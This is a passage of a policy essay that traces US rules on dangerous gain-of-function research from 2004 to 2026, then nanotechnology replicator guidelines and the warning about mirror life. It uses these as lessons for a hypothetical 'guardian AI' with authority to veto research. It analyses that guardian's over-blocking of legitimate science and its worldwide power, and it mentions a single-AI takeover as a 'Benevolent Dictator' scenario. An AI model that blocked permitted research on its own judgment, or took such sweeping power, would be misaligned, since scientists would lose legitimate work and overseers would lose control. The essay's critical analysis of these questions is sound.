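Papers per dollar is an imperfect measure of how much regulation hinders research. If funding jumped after the anthrax letters, some of the money would have gone into buildings and equipment long before any papers appeared, and the ratio would have fallen even without new rules. A before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the funding.

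We also can't tell from a count of papers whether the lost research was dangerous. Anthrax and Ebola certainly are, but the laws made vaccine trials more expensive as well as experiments that a terrorist might want to copy. *Pathogen Security* cites the scientists Casadevall and Relman, who suggested that such rules could hold back work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to biological attack.

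Some of the loss occurs without a refusal. Berger (2018), in *Opportunity Cost Case Studies*, gathered accounts from individuals and institutions of what they had lost because of the rules on select agents and dual-use research. Besides the time and money spent on compliance, she included indirect effects such as abandoned research, missed training and institutions losing the ability to work with select agents at all. The losses from over-blocking by a guardian AI would likewise include projects that scientists never proposed because they expected trouble, and these would not appear in a log of the AI's decisions.

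### Seven experiments and the bird flu papers

In 2004 the National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, often called the Fink Report. It recommended that reviewers look at seven kinds of "experiments of concern", described by their effects, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a disease more transmissible. The NSABB, the biosecurity advisory board whose 2007 categories appeared in the previous section, adopted the same approach.

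The NSABB's first hard case, in 2011, involved H5N1 bird flu, which had a death rate of more than 60 per cent in people but rarely spread between them. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it passed more easily between mammals. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, both teams wanted to find genetic markers that public health agencies could watch for in wild viruses. The board feared that the details would help somebody build a weapon, and asked them to delay publication while it considered the risk.

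By then the government-funded experiments were over. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research at this stage. In early 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on similar work, which lasted more than eight months. Both papers eventually came out that year.

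Seven categories of dangerous experiment had existed for years, and this work fitted them well, but nobody had used them to stop it at the proposal stage, when a refusal would have prevented the new viruses from being made. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, which draws on its authors' own experience, concludes that the NSABB probably did not anticipate what a problematic paper would look like until it had these two to consider.

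People still disagree about whether the flu work was dangerous enough to forbid. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) summarises both sides of the dispute. Many virologists think such experiments yield important knowledge about how viruses evolve and are acceptable under strict precautions. Critics answer that no precaution fully protects against human error, and that safer experiments could provide much of the same benefit.

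In 2012 the government adopted its first policy on "dual use research of concern". It covered a project only if the project involved an agent on a short list and was likely to produce one of several listed effects. A bird flu experiment like Fouchier's met both conditions. Requiring both kept the number of reviews small, since most laboratories could rule themselves out by checking whether their agent was on the list. But the policy did not cover experiments on unlisted organisms, however alarming their purpose.

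### The funding pause of 2014

The flu dispute made "gain of function" a political term. In the broadest sense, it covers any experiment that gives an organism a new property, including those that produced pest-resistant crops and the microbes that make human insulin. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for a much narrower class of experiments. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes the policy, which covered experiments that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals.

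The pause applied to every federal agency, and privately funded laboratories were asked to stop voluntarily, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*. Work on naturally occurring strains could continue unless scientists had reason to expect that it would strengthen them. Agency heads could also exempt a project if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the exemption required urgency as well as necessity. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, halted projects under the pause and later exempted some of them. An exemption meant that the benefit was urgent, so it doesn't prove that the original halt was a mistake or that the work was safe.

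One case shows how much depended on the word "reasonably". In 2016 EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation, told NIH that it planned to infect mice with hybrid coronaviruses under a five-year, $3.1 million grant that included work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Two NIH staff members replied that the experiments "appear to involve research covered under the pause", The Intercept (2021) reported. An internal NIH committee then let the proposal proceed, according to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. The group adds that the Chinese collaborators had already made the first hybrids by then.

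The staff and the committee were applying the same sentence to the same experiments. Since the sentence turned on what somebody could reasonably anticipate, neither reading was clearly wrong, and the committee had the last word. (Whether a laboratory accident caused the Covid-19 pandemic is a separate dispute.)

### The 2017 framework

The health department lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a framework for reviewing proposals. The framework identified pathogens by their likely effects instead of listing them by name. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that it applied to "potential pandemic pathogens", which had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Reviewers were concerned with pathogens that scientists had enhanced to this level. Naturally occurring pathogens did not count as enhanced,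 whatever their pandemic potential.

This definition would be fairly close to what a guardian AI needs, because it describes the catastrophe instead of naming today's examples. It is also narrow, since it excludes a virus that spreads easily but causes only a cold, as well as a deadly one that hardly spreads.

The framework also required reviewers to consider whether a safer experiment could replace the risky one. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, argued that this principle did not account for how different experiments can serve the same values. On his view, if an experiment is meant to protect the public from flu, the relevant alternatives include quite different research that would protect the public as well. Considering these alternatives makes it easier to refuse a dangerous project, but the reviewer then has to compare whole lines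 of research. According to Gillum and colleagues, virologists also warn that safer stand-in organisms often don't behave like the real virus.

In practice the framework stopped very little research. Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the department's review panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. It never saw the Wuhan experiments, which he thinks it should have reviewed. The funding agencies decided which proposals to send to the panel, and an agency that wanted to support a project had little reason to classify it as dangerous. The panel may have refused few proposals because few were dangerous, but it could not have caught dangerous proposals that it never received.

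### A policy that lasted no days

The Biden administration tried to simplify these rules in May 2024 with a single policy for dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and gave institutions a year to prepare. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers for two days to discuss how they would apply the policy. The participants supported its goals but found the text long, repetitive and ambiguous, with important terms undefined. Some said that those implementing it "literally don't know how to apply this". They expected two institutions with the same rules to reach different answers.

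The workshop shows that people with long experience of such rules could not tell from the policy's wording which research it covered. It cannot show how often two institutions would have disagreed about the same project, because the participants were invited to discuss a text. If professional reviewers who want to comply cannot tell which research is covered, a scientist under a guardian AI would probably have to guess too.

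On 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered officials to revise or replace it, so nobody found out how it would have worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already prepared for the old requirements.

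The new order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that makes it more harmful or more transmissible. To qualify, the research had to "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes and be capable of causing "significant societal consequences". The order did not list organisms. It required agencies to end funding for such work in China and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready.

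### What NIH stopped in 2025

Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would accept no new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, another NIH notice (2025) terminated support for such projects in the foreign countries covered by the order and suspended the others. By July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards.

The Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. NIH had flagged 12 of these under the outcome covering drug resistance and evasion of detection. In a letter, NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

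The group argued that the tuberculosis work was not dangerous. Most of the projects used common techniques to find out how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it. The resistance they studied already existed in patients. All the projects had passed peer review and complied with existing safety rules. Tuberculosis was killing about 1.3 million people a year. The American Society for Microbiology protested that the suspensions included research long recognised as essential to public health.

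Both groups want this research funded, so their judgement of its safety needs independent support. Britschgi reports that critics of gain-of-function research also disliked the list, because it included bacterial and fungal projects that posed little risk to the public and arguably did not meet the order's definition. People who want a strict ban and people who oppose one agree that these projects pose little risk, so over-blocking is the most likely reason they were listed.

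The critics were angrier about what the list left out, because it contained almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent opponent of this research, said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and should have ended. He accused the staff responsible for virology of nullifying the order by not reporting them. His claim about their motives is only one opponent's account, but if he is right about the projects, NIH blocked too little of the research the order mainly targeted and too much tuberculosis research.

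The wording of the order explains only part of this. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post in which NIH gave its account. Its infectious disease institute had to identify every project that could "potentially" fall under the definition. The staff did so, then cut the list to the projects they judged to be actually dangerous. Memoli considered this inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, leaving the final decisions to a later policy. According to the Treatment Action Group, which cites *The Washington Post*, he added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

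NIH could therefore say that it had never declared the tuberculosis projects dangerous, and had only paused them because they might be. But the pause had the same effect on the laboratories as a finding against them. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reported that the projects were still waiting in August 2026, more than a year after the pause began.

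A guardian AI told to stop anything potentially catastrophic until it had finished its assessment could cause the same kind of loss even if all its final decisions were right. It would presumably assess a project faster than a government department, but only if the assessment did not depend on results nobody had yet.

### The 2026 definition

The promised replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and describes the change as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Agencies plan to implement it in mid-November 2026, so no project has yet gone through the full process.

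Under the policy, research with a biological agent is dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. First, it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

1. making the agent's harmful consequences worse;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of an immunisation against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it evade detection;
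4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ability to disseminate it;
5. altering the range of hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. generating or reconstituting an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

Second, the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A footnote expands the first outcome to include the creation of mirror organisms, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules.

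The first condition combines three of the tests from the previous section. "Seeks" covers anyone who intends to produce the outcome, including a well-meaning virologist who intends no harm. "Achieves" covers results, even unexpected ones. "Substantial risk" requires a forecast. The 2025 order had only the first two tests, so a scientist who neither wanted a dangerous result nor had yet obtained one could argue that it did not cover her. The 2026 policy closes that gap by adding the third.

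Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both conditions. A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. Agencies may fund it if a federal review board concludes that it does not belong in the forbidden category. The drafters say research has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", even if they were far from certain. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

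That is a useful attempt to describe a probability in words, and it would stop a guardian AI from banning an experiment because of an unlikely chain of events. But the drafters did not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates forbidden research from research that may go to the board. A reviewer knows that a substantial risk must be greater than a non-trivial one, but has to decide how much greater.

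### Exemptions and reviewers

The policy does not prohibit the development of "essential medical products", or of medical countermeasures against bioterrorism and biological weapons. Under another footnote, reviewers must weigh a project's contribution to such countermeasures against its possible harm. A good medical reason now only counts in a project's favour, whereas the exception in the NSABB's 2007 category on immunisation kept an experiment with such a reason out of that category altogether.

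Agency heads can request a faster review, within 30 days, for research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, provided the potential benefits exceed the risks. The 2014 pause let agency heads exempt urgent work it would otherwise have stopped. The new procedure speeds up the board's decision but does not authorise anyone to fund research in the forbidden category.

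Research done purely on computers is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The exemption covers software that designs "novel forms of biological agents", but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify such an agent. The drafters also told the White House science office to convene a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* also describes an open letter from technology executives and scientists who fear that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from biological weapons.

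The line is easy to see because it depends only on whether someone has started making the organism, and it exempts a large amount of harmless modelling. But it relies on someone being able to stop people from making the organism, and a design that anyone can copy may reach people who never apply for a grant. A guardian AI could safely adopt the same exemption only if it could monitor every place where people might turn a design into an organism.

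The scientist leading a project makes the first judgement, in writing. If she thinks the research may fall into either category, she works with a committee of at least five people at her institution to assess its risks and benefits. The funding agency checks her answer. A single federal board then makes a recommendation on potential cases, within 90 days if practicable. Its members are to come from fields that include microbiology, medicine, law enforcement, ethics and agriculture. The board may also randomly audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declared their work not dangerous.

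If a project unexpectedly seems to meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report such a result, she and her institution can lose their current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

### What changed when the names went

Most biologists could ignore the 2012 policy because they did not work with a listed organism. The 2026 policy covers any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage materials, which, read literally, includes bread mould. Every life sciences project at an institution that receives federal life sciences funding now needs an evaluation, whoever pays for the project, though the ban itself applies only to federal money.

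A list of outcomes can cover a new or redesigned organism that nobody has named. Rules on mail-order DNA are changing in the same direction. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that, from 13 October 2026, companies must begin to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if these do not resemble anything on a government list. As of 2 October, the government had not issued its promised guidance on applying the new standard.

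Without the pathogen names, the second condition is almost the only thing that keeps ordinary science from being treated as dangerous, because the seven outcomes also cover much routine biology. For example, altering a virus so that it can no longer infect people changes its host range, and a more stable vaccine strain is a more stable biological agent. Neither should count as dangerous, because neither is likely to have serious consequences for society.

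The drafters define such consequences as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Their examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Those are sensible concerns for a government, but a guardian AI that used the same threshold would have to guard against farm trade losses as well as extinction. It could use the same kind of condition but would need to set the level of harm far higher.

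The requirement of serious consequences for society is also easy to leave out of a summary. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*, a page that explains the policy to the university's scientists, lists the seven outcomes and states that research which seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of them cannot receive federal funding. It doesn't mention the requirement, so anyone who followed it would think the ban much wider than it is. The omission may just be careless, but an institution that could lose five years of funding for missing a dangerous project, and nothing for discouraging a safe one, has a strong incentive to be too strict.

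Under the new test, the virologists from the previous section, who study how a virus might escape a vaccine, could model the escape on a computer without coming under the ban. If they made such a virus, they would be seeking the second outcome, and the decision would depend on how much harm the virus could do if it got out. Unlike the 2012 policy, the new one doesn't require the virus to be on a list, so the decision starts with this harder question.

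### Objections and replies

The main complaint about the policy is its breadth. ASM (2026) objected that the definitions are broad, the penalty for a violation is high, and the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is "ambiguous as written". It expects the ban to weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness".

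Others doubt that the new reviewers are necessary. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection control consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. In the same article, the hospital infection specialist Shahbaz Salehi argued that people can prevent infectious threats only by continuing to study the most dangerous pathogens safely.

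NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defends the ban by arguing that some categories of research are too risky to pursue at all. At the signing of the 2025 order he went further, saying that the research doesn't protect anyone from pandemics and that an accidental leak might cause one. In his *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he presents independent review and strong enforcement as improvements on the old system. The health department adds that it will keep supporting vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. A US government editorial carried by VOA said more starkly that scientific progress must "never come at the expense of public safety or national security". Taken literally, that principle would rule out most work with live pathogens, since all of it carries some risk.

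When the 2025 order appeared, supporters answered the criticism that its definition was too broad. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, had told *Nature* that the definition would ban all virology. In reply, Biosafety Now's *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research* quoted the virologist Mike Imperiale's remark that the disputed experiments are a "really tiny part" of research on infectious diseases, and argued that banning them would not cripple the field.

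Gronvall and Biosafety Now could both be right, because Gronvall was talking about the wording and Biosafety Now about the experiments its members want to stop. The 2025 suspensions support Gronvall's worry, since officials applying the order's text stopped tuberculosis research that hardly anybody had wanted to ban. The suspensions are weaker evidence about the 2026 policy, which adds a definition of likelihood and a board to sort uncertain cases. If the board clears the suspended tuberculosis projects soon after it starts, the policy's defenders will have a good reply. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps those projects paused until the agency has its own rules and the review system exists.

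The two sides also disagree about whether the most dangerous experiments help prevent pandemics, and a clearer definition would not settle that. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed some of the 2025 order's measures against misuse but warned that the order threatened research essential for pandemic preparedness.

### What a guardian could copy

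Several parts of the 2026 policy would work in a guardian AI's mandate. The guardian could stop a project only when it involved both a dangerous kind of outcome and a severe enough consequence. It could ignore outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, and send uncertain projects to a review with a deadline. It could also check a sample of the projects it had allowed, which is the only way to find ones it should have blocked before they cause an accident.

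The rest of the system depends on people in ways that would be hard to reproduce. It starts with a scientist who understands her own experiment and has to describe it truthfully on a form, which someone who wanted to make a weapon would not fill in. Even honest scientists are poorly placed to judge their own work, and Gillum and colleagues cite research showing that high-status investigators often resist safety requirements.

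The definition of likelihood also depends on what human experts would expect. A guardian could consult them, but that would take time and reveal sensitive projects to more people. If it used its own forecast instead, the affected scientists would have no agreed standard for disputing it.

Withholding funding restricts research less than a guardian's veto would. When NIH suspended the tuberculosis grants, the experiments remained legal, and a laboratory with other funding could in principle have continued them. This limited both the damage from over-blocking and the protection against dangerous research. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work, would require new legislation. A guardian with worldwide authority could stop privately funded work too, but then no other funder could rescue a project it had stopped by mistake.

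Outsiders could also see some of what went wrong in 2025. Journalists obtained Memoli's letter, the Treatment Action Group counted the grants, and Ebright could say which kinds of project were missing. Outsiders could scrutinise a guardian's decisions in the same way only if its designers made it publish them in enough detail for scientists to recognise the research.

The policy requires officials to review it at least every four years, and so far they have changed the definition more often than that. Goertzel's AI Nanny would have a strong inhibition against changing its own goals. If its designers had included the 2012 definition in those goals, it would still be checking research against a list of pathogens. They would do better to keep the definition outside the fixed goals, in a document that people could amend, though whoever controlled the amendments would then control much of what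 the guardian did.

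## Nanotechnology and mirror life, where the line must come before the technology

American officials could keep revising their definition of dangerous biology because they kept learning from real experiments where it failed. That may not be possible with machines that copy themselves in the wild or bacteria made of mirror-image molecules. Nobody has built either, and the scientists who fear them think a single escape might be impossible to reverse. A guardian AI would have to stop the work before anybody had a finished example to study. But the early steps toward both are ordinary chemistry and medicine, so it would also have to decide how far the research could go.

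### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products of any size by putting each molecule exactly where a design calls for it, then joining the resulting parts. The Foresight Institute hoped it would supply new medical techniques and cheap building materials with 50 times the strength-to-weight ratio of titanium. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found no consensus on whether it is feasible and little explicit interest in it among academics.

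A machine that places molecules one by one would take an extremely long time to make anything large enough to hold. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler suggested that such machines, which he called assemblers, could first build copies of themselves. One assembler would become two, then four, and after 30 doublings there would be about a billion. The same growth would be disastrous if the machines escaped and could feed on whatever they found, a scenario people came to call "grey goo". Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

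Freitas and Merkle also cite an analysis by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which found that grey goo would need to combine five capabilities, including mobility, in one small package. A machine missing any one of them presumably could not overrun anything. Grey goo is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, and a regulator could intervene at several points.

### Active shields

Drexler proposed defending against hostile replicators with an "active shield", a network of machines that would detect attacks and respond to them. This is an early form of the guardian idea, since the shield would act automatically and everywhere. But it would respond to dangerous devices, not to research. Nobody would need to define dangerous research if people built the shield before the attackers were ready and it detected every attack.

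Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, compares this kind of defence to an immune system. He admits that skilled attackers might reprogram it to attack itself, as the body does in an autoimmune disease. He also thinks it may need replicators, with built-in safety controls, to respond quickly enough. If it does, a guardian AI that banned all self-replicating machines would also ban part of the defence against them.

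Someone would also have to control a shield with that much power. In their 2017 paper *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann looked for a design that would not put one government or one machine in charge. They consider defence against a nanotechnological attack much more achievable than prevention, but think defence would still take very thorough monitoring. Satellites can help inspectors find a nuclear weapons programme, but inspectors looking for hostile nanotechnology would have to watch small laboratories where a few people use general-purpose equipment, and verify what they made at the molecular level.

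The paper compares three kinds of surveillance. A government that watches everybody tends to abuse the power. If citizens can watch the government too, they may restrain it, but nobody keeps any privacy. The paper favours a decentralised network of automatic monitors that reveals nothing to humans unless somebody meets a clear criterion that everyone agreed to beforehand. Its precedent is ThinThread, which William Binney, a senior official, started at the US National Security Agency. ThinThread encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause to connect the person with a serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked the protections. The precedent shows that officials can drop such limits even after engineers have built them.

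In the proposed shield, the monitors would watch one another and act at once against any that malfunctioned. The designers would publish their plans, and rival powers would switch the system on at the same moment. The authors "see no simple answer" to the risk that a country which was ready first might attack instead, and that fear of this could lead even a peaceful rival to strike.

This design spreads out the power that Goertzel would concentrate in his Nanny. Peterson and colleagues call a takeover by a single AI a "Benevolent Dictator" scenario at best. Even with the power spread out, somebody still has to draw the line by writing the criteria that trigger the alarm. In a laboratory with general-purpose equipment, those criteria would have to distinguish a weapon from a medicine when each was still only a few molecules in a flask.

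### The Foresight guidelines

Drexler, Ralph Merkle and others met at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to write rules for molecular manufacturing before the technology existed. The version that the Foresight Institute published in June 2000 has one firm rule about replicators, the one Kurzweil cited, which bans them from copying themselves in a natural environment. It only discourages mutation outside sealed laboratories and machines that could evolve.

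They also described features that would make a replicator safer. It could depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside, as Kurzweil had favored. It could be set to stop working on a certain date, and it should leave a record of its copying. A device that contained its own blueprint would have to encrypt it, so that any copying error would scramble the design instead of producing a mutant that might work.

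An inspector could check the plans for most of these features. That is a great advantage because testing the firm rule directly would be unsafe. Somebody would have to release a machine to find out for certain whether it can reproduce in the wild. Freitas and Merkle catalogued 137 design properties of replicators, and Jacobstein treats each one as a potential point of control.

The guidelines were voluntary, and their drafters endorsed no treaty. They argued that a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Goertzel might answer that this is why the world needs a guardian, since a machine with worldwide reach could find the last violators. The guardian would then have to be almost perfect, because the ban would also stop the law-abiding developers, who are the people most likely to build a defence.

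### A broad ban and a narrow one

"Nanotechnology" covers far more than replicators. If the word means any technology smaller than 100 nanometres, as Jacobstein points out, then most of chemistry qualifies. Peterson and colleagues use a scale of four levels:

1. chemical synthesis, nanomaterials, the etching of very small patterns, and biotechnology;
2. large molecules that assemble themselves with atomic precision, and tools that move matter with the same precision;
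3. molecular systems, modelled on living cells or on machines, that make other things;
4. fast, large-scale manufacturing with atomic precision.

They expect substantial risks only at the fourth level, which in 2017 they thought was still decades away.

A ban on nanotechnology would therefore begin with the harmless levels. It would stop work on drugs, computer memory, water filters and the self-assembling drug container from the earlier example. It would also end DNA nanotechnology, in which researchers fold strands of DNA into tiny shapes, and scanning probe microscopy, which can show and even move single atoms. Open Philanthropy lists both of these active fields as possible routes to molecular manufacturing. People may inhale particles of present-day nanomaterials or absorb them through the skin, but Jacobstein expects extensions of existing health and environmental rules to deal with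 these hazards.

A ban on self-replicating machines would cover almost nothing that laboratories do now, but it would still need careful wording. The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started in 2004, makes 3D printers that print many of their own parts, and some enthusiasts call them self-replicating machines. Jacobstein's definition excludes them because it requires an autonomous replicator to contain all the machinery needed to build a device like itself, as well as the instructions and the means to interpret them. A RepRap printer needs a person to supply the missing parts and assemble the copy.

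The narrow ban gives up little if useful manufacturing does not need replicators, as Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in their 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarises the paper as showing that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not copy themselves. Jacobstein, who built the argument into his guidelines, describes a factory of single-purpose tools that join small parts into larger ones. The factory could make any number of copies of a product but could not copy itself. A machine taken out of it would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

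Drexler had done more than anyone to spread the fear of replicators, so his later view that they are unnecessary carries some weight. But he also had a reason to calm people, because he blamed talk of grey goo for hampering rational debate about his field. Both designs he compared exist only on paper, and an engineer who tried to build the factory might find that self-copying machines were easier to make.

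The narrow ban would also leave much of the danger unaddressed, because a guardian whose mandate covered only replicators could not stop someone from mass-producing weapons. Jacobstein thinks the main risks of molecular factories come from what people make in them, which could include large quantities of cheap, very strong weapons. He adds that a determined group could deliberately engineer a free-living replicator, though with considerable difficulty. Peterson and colleagues also worry more about deliberate abuse than about accidents.

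### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth almost always uses just one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA and RNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It would fit Jacobstein's description of an autonomous replicator, although biochemists would have made it instead of engineers.

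In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned against building mirror organisms. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and several scientists who had once hoped to create such organisms. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might be possible within 10 to 30 years.

Their reasons come from the importance of shape in biology. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check also depend on those shapes. A mirror bacterium might escape them all. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* distinguishes the risk of deadly infections that the body fails to detect from the risk that the bacterium spreads as an invasive species among plants and animals. The bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could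 use, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that without predators its numbers might grow anyway.

Scientists had earlier concluded from the same facts that mirror life would be safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the enthusiasm for it in *Regenesis*, a book by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis. Because mirror organisms would not interact with the rest of life, they seemed to offer a safely contained place for experiments and an industrial biology that no natural virus could infect. Church later signed the warning in *Science*. A guardian that consulted the experts when *Regenesis* came out might well have classed mirror life as a safety measure.

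The current forecast is also uncertain. According to the Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on kz24.news, British scientific advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also hinder it from infecting ordinary cells. The UK Government Office for Science held an expert meeting on mirror life in January 2025. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* quotes the meeting's record: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being."

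Drawing the line before the technology exists makes it hard to correct an over-strict rule in the usual way. In the 1970s, biologists called for a pause on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The research later continued under NIH guidelines, which the agency gradually relaxed. The Foresight drafters took this as their model, but those biologists could go on doing experiments and learning from them. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that James Smith, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, told a symposium in Japan that nobody should create mirror life unless data dispel the concerns. Tests on separate mirror molecules could supply some of that data, but the decisive experiment would be to create mirror life, which the rule forbids.

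### Where to stop on the way to a mirror cell

Chemists have reached the first stage on the path to a mirror cell. They already make mirror versions of small molecules and short proteins, because the body breaks them down slowly and they could make long-lasting drugs. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* also describes emerging work on mirror enzymes. A much later stage would be a complete mirror system for reading genes and making proteins, and the last would be a cell that feeds, grows and divides. In *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, first author of the *Science* paper, told Scientific American that she could list the remaining steps and that none relied on a breakthrough that might never happen.

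If scientists can list the steps toward mirror life, a regulator can in principle forbid any one of them. Most proposals would forbid the last. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' proceedings of a workshop, distinguishes mirror molecules from self-sufficient mirror cells that can reproduce. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for limits on work aimed at mirror life and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, but would leave scientists free to make useful mirror molecules. The new American policy on high-risk biology mentions the creation of mirror organisms but not mirror molecules in general.

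Several meetings in 2025 addressed the question, including a Carnegie Endowment workshop on international governance in May, a conference in Paris in June and a technical workshop in Manchester in September. That September, Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations of Adamala and her co-authors. The limits were still unsettled in March 2026, when, according to ECOticias, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to clarify the red lines. ECOticias also reports that two funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have refused to pay for work to create mirror organisms. Another international conference met in Singapore on 28 September 2026.

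Hardly anybody defends building a mirror cell. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea. Researchers disagree about work that stops short of a cell. ECOticias reports that many question how far restrictions should reach into basic mirror biology, which could lead to drugs, diagnostic tests and safer manufacturing. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* objects that much of the discussion has concentrated on the dangers, and calls for considering the opportunities as well.

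An essay from summer 2025 by John H. Evans, Craig Callender and three colleagues offers a compromise. They propose points on the path to mirror life where researchers would stop and discuss whether to continue. This would protect useful work, since a project could go ahead after the discussion. A reply in Issues in Science and Technology, *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, called the procedure an excellent way for legitimate researchers to debate work close to mirror life. It objected that the essay paid too little attention to people who might build and release mirror organisms to cause a catastrophe. Such people would not attend the discussion, and could use whatever its participants had decided to publish.

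The objection also applies to a ban that begins only with the finished mirror cell. If laboratories may lawfully complete every stage except the last, someone who wanted to cause harm would have only one step left to take in secret, and a guardian would have to catch them during that step. An earlier ban would give the guardian more time but would also block more medical research.

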